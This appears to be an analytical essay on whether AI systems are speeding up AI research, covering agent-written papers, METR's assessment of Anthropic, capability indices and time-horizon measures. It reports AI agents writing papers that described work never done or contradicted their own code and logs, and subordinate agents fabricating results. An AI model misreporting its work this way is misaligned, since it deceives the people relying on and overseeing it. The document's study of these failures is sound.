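A larger test in October included newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked scientists, most from American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and to list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The 15 problems, all solvable by computation alone, came mainly from physics, chemistry and materials science, with some from scientific machine learning. Nine agents wrote a paper on each problem, taking about 14 hours per paper on average.

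None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check. The most common reasons for failing were that a paper described work the agent had never done, didn't match its own code, or reported numbers that contradicted the experiment records. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, and only two other agents passed it on any paper.

The standard was strict, since missing a single condition was enough to fail, and no human follow-ups were graded the same way for comparison. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, so its lead over the others is somewhat suspect. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that agents need only a clear target, because some of the problems had one, such as reconstructing functions faster than existing methods do, and no agent passed those either.

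The two studies have conflicting findings on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues looked through the agents' code and logs and found no invented results in the final papers. On five occasions a subordinate agent had made up or misrepresented a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught it each time. Perhaps such instructions help a great deal. If they don't, automated research needs human checkers, and checking becomes a bottleneck.

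How much these failures matter for self-improvement depends on how AI progress happens. Kirgis and colleagues concede that nobody outside the companies knows how much of it comes from open-ended research and how much from raising well-defined scores. The history in the previous section seems to include both. Better training data has contributed a great deal, and the search for it looks like a task that can be scored, because a developer can train a small model on each candidate dataset and compare the results. The transformer, which accounts for much of the measured gain in efficiency, looks more like the product of open-ended research. Agents with the present mix of strengths might therefore speed up progress within the current approach for a while, but progress might then slow until a person or an AI makes an advance comparable to the transformer.

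AI systems have also shown signs of research judgement in simpler settings. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. This is easier than noticing that both ideas are bad, which is roughly what the agents in the August study needed to do. But developers can measure and train the ability to choose between ideas.

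### AI that improves part of its own production

Some developers have used AI to improve the tools that produce AI, without comparing its performance with that of humans. The best-known case is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the model then builds on the better ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made a kernel used to train its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

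Engineers chose the kernel and the test, and AlphaEvolve found a way to make the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and the faster kernel helps to train their successors, so the system did help to improve the models it runs on, but only slightly. If efficiency triples every year, developers gain 1% about every three days. The small saving also shows a bottleneck. The kernel must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. To get large gains this way, AI would have to find improvements in a great many parts of the process.

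Other automated loops work on small models. In Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small transformer, runs it briefly and checks the result against a fixed target. Kirgis and colleagues list it alongside a larger search by the company Prime Intellect, whose agents trained a small language model faster than the human baseline. In both cases, people set the target, and there was no direct feedback because the improved models were far too small to do the research that had improved them. A frontier company could try the discoveries on its own models, but they might not work at that scale.

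OpenAI made a more ambitious claim in July 2026, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Several weeks would be a substantial saving on one project, but a larger model helping to train a smaller one doesn't amount to recursive self-improvement.

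AI can also improve the software around a model, such as the tools and instructions that turn it into an agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching collection of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps or discards them according to their scores on coding tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE2, which applies a similar idea to research. An outer loop alters the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments, tests each change on separate benchmarks, and keeps the changes that score better.

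A loop like this can look impressive just because it starts from a bad agent, but AIDE2 is compared with a human-designed agent that would be meaningful to beat. That agent scored higher than six others on 18 machine-learning research tasks, although the margins among the leaders were small compared with the variation from run to run.

The feedback in these loops is real and quick, because a better agent can be used immediately. But the model inside the agent stays the same, which is why Ord expects such gains to run out. People also decide which benchmarks count. The Darwin Gödel Machine is further limited because parts of its search procedure stay fixed however good its agents become.

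Automated paper writing covers more of the research process but is weaker evidence of improvement. AI Scientist-v2, from the company Sakana, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. Three of its manuscripts went to reviewers at a 2025 workshop attached to a major conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference on language research, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

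But peer review is a noisy test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A company can also generate many papers cheaply, submit them all and announce only the successes, though AI Scientist-v2 reported all three of its submissions. Neither system's paper made the next version of the system any better, so these demonstrations show that AI can carry out the steps of research from start to finish and sometimes satisfy reviewers, but not that its research feeds back into improving itself.

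### Varying AI labour and computing power

All these experiments measure one programmer or one agent at a time, working on a problem someone else chose. Models of an intelligence explosion depend instead on how much a whole laboratory speeds up when it gets more or better AI researchers but no more chips. Company records don't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates from them support opposite conclusions.

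A frontier company could test whether chips limit AI research by randomly giving some of its research teams twice the usual budget for AI agents, others twice the usual chips for experiments, and others both. It could then compare their progress over several months. If teams with only extra agents barely outperformed teams with the usual resources, while teams with both made much more progress, chips would be the bottleneck. If extra agents alone helped nearly as much as having both, a software explosion would look much more likely.

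No company has published such an experiment. It would be expensive and messy, because a company has a limited number of teams, those teams learn from one another's discoveries, and managers in a race will not want to withhold resources from a promising project to create a control group. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend more modest randomised trials that compare people with AI on research tasks, though they admit that even these take far more effort than running benchmarks or surveying staff. A company would have to repeat either kind of experiment with each new model, because a single trial could measure the uplift from today's AI, but self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much that uplift grows from one model to the next.

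## Measurements inside the AI companies

METR went through Anthropic's records to check whether the company's models had started to improve faster, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. This is the most direct published evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research, though a randomised trial of a whole laboratory, which no one has run, would be better.

### What METR found at Anthropic

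Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica adds that the scores included those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

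The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one way of analysing the data. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the measured acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 is probably more accurate.

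METR bases its overall judgement on more than the index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but says 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this view to most of the METR staff on the project, which implies that some did not share it.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning the increase over the old pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors helped in late 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October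 2025* (2026), METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

The speed-up does not come from AI doing the research by itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as two conditions. Progress must be, or the company must expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company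 was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

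The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising gradually, from at least 1.5 times in one autumn model's documentation to about 1.7 times in another's.

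### How much weight the figure can bear

Anthropic removed a lot of material, including the key intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It had the right to redact anything non-public, and it told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz infers that METR was allowed to make only part of its case publicly and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

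The redactions weaken some findings much more than others. The rise in the AECI hardly depends on hidden evidence, since METR published a chart of the scores. But Cotra says that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for the present pace, so outsiders who repeat the 80% figure are relying almost entirely on METR's judgement.

There are also smaller worries about the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all this and added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

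In the week of METR's report, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company about to sell shares has a reason to want an outsider to announce that its research has doubled in speed. However, Anthropic's public statements had all put the acceleration lower than METR did, which suggests that it was not trying to inflate the figure. The financial motive is a poor reason to think METR's result is wrong, though it does strengthen the case for repeating METR's access elsewhere. METR also depended on data that Anthropic chose to supply, and the company could refuse requests.

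A more serious limit is that the AECI tracks tasks whose answers can be checked, which are the tasks developers can most easily train for. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, leaving out the words "on well-specified tasks", and most people will have heard that version. METR warns that progress on broader work may be different, that overfitting to benchmarks could have pushed its estimate up, and that Anthropic's models are running out of benchmark questions they can't answer. The agents that wrote such poor papers on open-ended questions in August would have looked much better on a scored test. Yet well-specified tasks make up a good part of AI research, so faster progress on them would still matter for a feedback loop.

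The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another possible cause of the acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. The best ECI scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed no similar change until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. Both companies' scores followed a roughly straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's change, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

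This is a good objection, and METR partly concedes it by saying that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. METR argues that AI explains why the pace is *still* high, but its reasons are among the things Anthropic removed. The two explanations predict different trends, since a new training method should raise the pace once to a new, steady level, while growing help from AI should keep raising it.

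The chart can also be read in more than one way. With only the public models, it could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but part of the gain would come from one bigger model.

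I would not expect the true figure to be as low as 1, since nearly every way of cutting the data gives some speed-up.

The public evidence seems to support a range of about 1.4 to 2, though how much of that AI caused is quite uncertain.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up of researchers

Ajeya Cotra argues that a doubled pace implies something much more dramatic about the people doing the research. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material.

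**Algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast.** Effective compute grows through training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute has kept growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Suppose they used to supply a share *s* of the growth. For the total to double, they must now improve faster by a factor of

m = 1 + 1/s

m is 3 if algorithms supplied half the old growth, and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra gives this range, then widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. If the right overall figure is 1.4 and algorithms supplied half the old growth, m is only 1.8.

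**Researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work.** Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally to research and that each can partly make up for the other, so the speed of progress depends on the square root of each. If compute for experiments has stayed on its earlier trend, speeding up progress by a factor of m takes m² times as much labour, which gives 4 to 9.

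If labour counts for only a third of research effort, the square becomes a cube, and the range is 8 to 27. If labour can hardly replace compute, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace. A doubling that came from AI labour would therefore be evidence against the strictest versions of the compute bottleneck. But if Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips than the old trend implied, a much smaller contribution from AI would explain the same doubling.

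**AI's help must have grown since the acceleration began.** Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the uplift to labour at perhaps 10, and says that much more or much less is plausible.

She pictures a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. She does not mean that each researcher now has a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

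The premises only loosely determine that number, as an example shows. Suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year but have improved at twice that pace for six months, returns to research effort (r) are 1, and nobody duplicates anyone's work. Starting the acceleration takes a fourfold uplift. After six months, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace, so research effort has to be 1.7 times higher to keep up the new one. With labour at half the weight, that takes three times the labour, which raises the required uplift to 12. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following.

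| Assumption changed | Uplift needed at the start | Uplift needed after six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times as fast, not 2 | 9 | 81 |
| Algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Labour is a third of research effort, not half | 8 | 42 |
| Compute for experiments rises by the same factor as labour | 2 | 3.5 |
| r is 2, not 1 | 4 | 6.9 |

Nobody believes that Anthropic's researchers work 81 times as fast, so the upper end of Cotra's second step is hard to reconcile with her final figure unless the acceleration is very recent or returns are much higher than most estimates. The lower end fits reasonably well. But a modest increase in research compute reduces the implied speedup to three or four times, and the public evidence doesn't rule that out.

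Cotra points out that 10 is close to the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report. This adds little support. EconoTimes explains that 12 is the upper end of informal polls on the company's chat system, and that METR gave the polls limited weight because people had answered without much thought.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*, and they sound more impressive than METR's. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI.

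The share of code written by AI is the least informative of these measurements. It depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of this kind and put the share at about 50% for merged code, but nearer 90% when single-use scripts were included. Even a share of 100% would be weak evidence of faster research. If a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and AI reduces that time to zero, the researcher works only about 1.4 times as fast.

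Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years. But no manager would have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so they were worth less than that to Anthropic.

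The March poll avoids that problem because it asked about projects people would have worked on anyway. It still relies on people judging their own speed, which the programmers in METR's 2025 trial got badly wrong. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower than the poll suggested. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

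These numbers conflict less with METR's than they seem to. Cotra's steps can be worked backwards from a fourfold uplift to labour. If compute for experiments stays on its old path, algorithms improve about twice as fast, and if algorithms supply half of all progress, the models improve 1.5 times as fast. The same company could therefore truthfully report eight times the code, four times the output and 1.5 times the progress. People who quote the code figure as a measure of progress are making a mistake that the company itself warns against.

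Anthropic also tests each new model on the same research task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent about a week on it. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

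Anthropic also tested its models' judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview saw only what came before each moment, and it proposed a better next step than the human 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The improvement is notable, but the 64% itself means little because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, and another copy of Claude judged the proposals.

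Anthropic concedes that people are still better at choosing problems and at knowing when an approach has failed. It argues that this may not matter much, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

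### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

In October 2026, a few weeks before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

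On 29 November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. By this he meant AI that helps build its successors.

Both statements can be true. As in chip-making, a company may need more help every year just to keep up its usual pace, so AI could be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview, or executives may speak more freely in interviews than their companies do in technical reports.

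The contrast with Anthropic is harder to explain, but the companies may differ in how much work they hand over to AI. By August, Anthropic's models were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, while at Google DeepMind about 12% of code changes needed no human steering or contribution. These figures measure different things, so they suggest a difference in automation but can't show how large it is.

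Each company also uses its own index and compares itself with its own past, so their baselines differ. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate among the reasons its figure for Anthropic could be too high. If nostalgebraist is right that each company speeds up when it masters reasoning training, the timing of that step could determine whether a company shows a break or a steady line, regardless of how much its AI systems were helping its researchers.

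The two reports explain fast progress differently. Google DeepMind credited compute and organisation for a model above the trend. METR credited AI for most of a year of above-trend scores, though it had ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute as another explanation. Some of the disagreement may be over how to describe the same situation, in which a company's researchers have better tools and many more chips at once.

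METR, an outside team, examined Anthropic's data, whereas Google DeepMind reported on itself, so METR's result deserves somewhat more weight. But Google DeepMind is one of the largest AI developers, and its steady pace counts against any claim that AI has begun to speed up the whole industry.

### Whether the doubled pace can sustain itself

Cotra assumes, as a reasonable default, that better AI will speed up researchers more and more, and says that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. This moves from claim 2, that AI speeds up AI research, to claims 3 and 4, that the speed-up sustains itself and quickly yields superintelligence. A doubled pace is much weaker evidence for claims 3 and 4 than for claim 2.

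Consider a feedback loop with a strength of 0.5, half of what it needs to sustain itself. When people and chips bring about a 1% improvement in algorithms, the loop adds another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Once such a loop has settled down, algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without it. In general, the multiple is

1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore corresponds to a strength of 0.5 to 0.67. In their September calibration, Cunningham and colleagues put the strength at 0.56, which by this formula would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast. So the acceleration METR found is roughly what one would expect from a loop still well short of the threshold. If the outside inputs stopped growing, progress in such a loop would fade.

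The formula describes a loop that has settled, and Anthropic's may not have. A loop that was still strengthening would also pass through a doubled pace as it sped up. METR's comparison of one rate before October 2025 with one rate since then can't show whether the pace is still rising, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

Cotra's third step makes continued acceleration harder than she suggests. In the worked example above, where the uplift has to reach 12 after six months, it would have to grow ninefold over the next year, to 108, just to hold the doubled pace. Taken at face value, the staff estimates rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, an annual rate of between six- and sevenfold, which is not quite enough. If r were 2, threefold growth would hold the pace, and growth at the rate of the staff estimates would keep raising it. The polls are too informal to settle whether uplift is growing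 fast enough, but this is the right comparison to make, and better measurements have begun. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised pilot, people using the newer model Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast on one task as people using Opus 4.6.

Any such growth also has to come from the AI itself and not from a larger budget. A company that runs ten times as many agents will see its researchers speed up even if its models stay the same. Anthropic could afford to expand its internal use of AI very quickly, as OpenAI has done, because its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

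Compute for experiments raises the same problem. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips to test their ideas. It uses a model that weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45. If both rose by the same factor, AI labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration METR credited to AI, or 44% of the total instead of 80%.

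Tadepalli infers the number of extra chips from what a sensible company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many it added. If each additional chip cost more than the last, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI's share would be higher. If there would have been no reason to buy the chips without AI, then AI can fairly be credited with causing the acceleration. But self-sustaining acceleration has to continue when the supply of chips stops growing, so the chips still count as an outside input when judging whether the acceleration is self-sustaining.

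The spending is partly a feedback loop too, since better models earn money for more chips, but it can't keep growing tenfold a year for long because the industry's chip supply isn't growing that fast. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a company still buying chips this quickly might not notice one. Anthropic could make the test much more informative by publishing, alongside its index, how much compute it uses each quarter for experiments and for running its own AI researchers. If the index kept accelerating while both uses of compute grew no faster than before, it would be hard to believe that the self-improvement loop was below the threshold.

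## Signs of acceleration visible from outside

Few people will ever see the records that METR examined at Anthropic. Everyone else has to work out what public signs an intelligence explosion would produce, and whether any have appeared yet. If one were under way, test scores should be rising at an increasing rate. People should also be making more discoveries with AI, especially better algorithms, because those would in turn improve AI. The wider economy should change too, though perhaps only much later.

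METR proposed a threshold for acceleration in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), which asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow more in some two-year period before 2029 than in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, progress that used to take a year would take four months. The doubled pace at Anthropic is below this threshold, and Chan and colleagues set a still higher one for an intelligence explosion.

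### The public capability index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on one scale although they have taken different tests. The method comes from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, and each test item has a difficulty b and a slope a, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of success is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If a, which sets how steeply success rises with ability, is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time. Old and new models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as models in between link them through shared tests. Epoch AI scales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

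Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight possible curves on four measures of progress, fitting each curve to early data and checking how well it predicted later models' results. One was a hyperbola, the curve with a mathematical singularity. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures, the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Overall, a pair of straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for models without reasoning training. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

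This fits nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's scores, which is that a new training method caused a single change of pace. But several curves that keep bending upwards predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't rule out continued acceleration.

The fourth measure, built from a set of programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that developers haven't trained for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

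### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon has had more influence on the debate than any other public measure. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as a way of expressing AI ability in human terms. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

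P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

The curve of an AI model's success rate against task length can be quite flat. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours in early 2026, meaning it completed about half of tasks that long, but its 80% horizon was only one hour. On the same curve, it would finish about a quarter of 100-hour tasks.

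METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of the time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do what an employee who knows the job does in a day. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

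Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post on the same update, put the doubling time since 2024 at about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. The writer expected the old pace to return in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning had grown from a small base and would soon use too much of the companies' compute to keep growing as fast.

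That slowdown hasn't come. On 20 November, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. In April, the journalist Timothy Lee had calculated that, at the older pace, models would reach week-long tasks some time in 2027.

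But the doubling time hasn't shortened since January either, and a strengthening feedback loop ought to shorten it. On this measure, progress since 2024 looks like a steady exponential about twice as fast as the old one.

Much of the gain also depends on letting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Under that restriction, models such as GPT-5.5 could handle questions that take a person about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that models are improving far more slowly at answering immediately than at tasks they have time to work through.

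### Why the top of the scale is hard to read

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and by spring it was running out of them. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

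Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but somebody has to time people doing them. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off for it. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in January's set had measured human times. METR estimated the rest, and the November update relies on estimates for even longer tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with the uncertainty about human times included. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because if every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double and the slope would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For instance, METR may have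 had stronger people do the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

The same multiple of the horizon can also represent very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't account for the speed-up. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed most of the easier range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, while the horizon was doubling about every six months. The faster doublings came later, in the harder range.

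Even a clear upward bend in the horizon would be ambiguous, because it might occur without AI having sped up any research. Todd reports that many people expect this, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own errors on a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. One of his readers replied that people don't work this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature can't necessarily lead a project of a million lines.

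The November update also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is a similar gap within programming. In March, METR reported in its running *Notes* that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed an automatic test.

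### Whether discoveries have sped up

New discoveries are harder to game than benchmarks, which reuse problems that somebody has already solved or at least set. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records of discoveries, whether made by people or AI, to look for a change in pace around January 2026.

The change was plainest in computer security, where people look for flaws that an attacker could use.

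| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

Many of the new flaws were minor. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws disclosed grew by 45%, while the number that attackers are known to have used grew by 10%. However, attacks can come months or years after a disclosure.

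The evidence from mathematics was less clear. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main online archive in July, up from 377 in January. But paper counts are a poor measure of discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers in the same archive contained no more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that the theorems were no less prone to error. Cunningham and Rush preferred to count solved problems from well-known lists of open problems, and found three that people had solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. They called this weak evidence of acceleration.

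Cunningham and Rush found no clear change in the rate of progress on algorithms, which matter most for self-improvement. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013. AI set a record in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly and contributed five improvements to a similar contest for a small language model, but the rate of improvement didn't change noticeably in either contest. Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling after so many announcements of optimisations made by AI. They suggest that people may have spent far more money on finding security flaws, that AI may suit some fields better than others, and that AI companies may keep their best algorithms to themselves.

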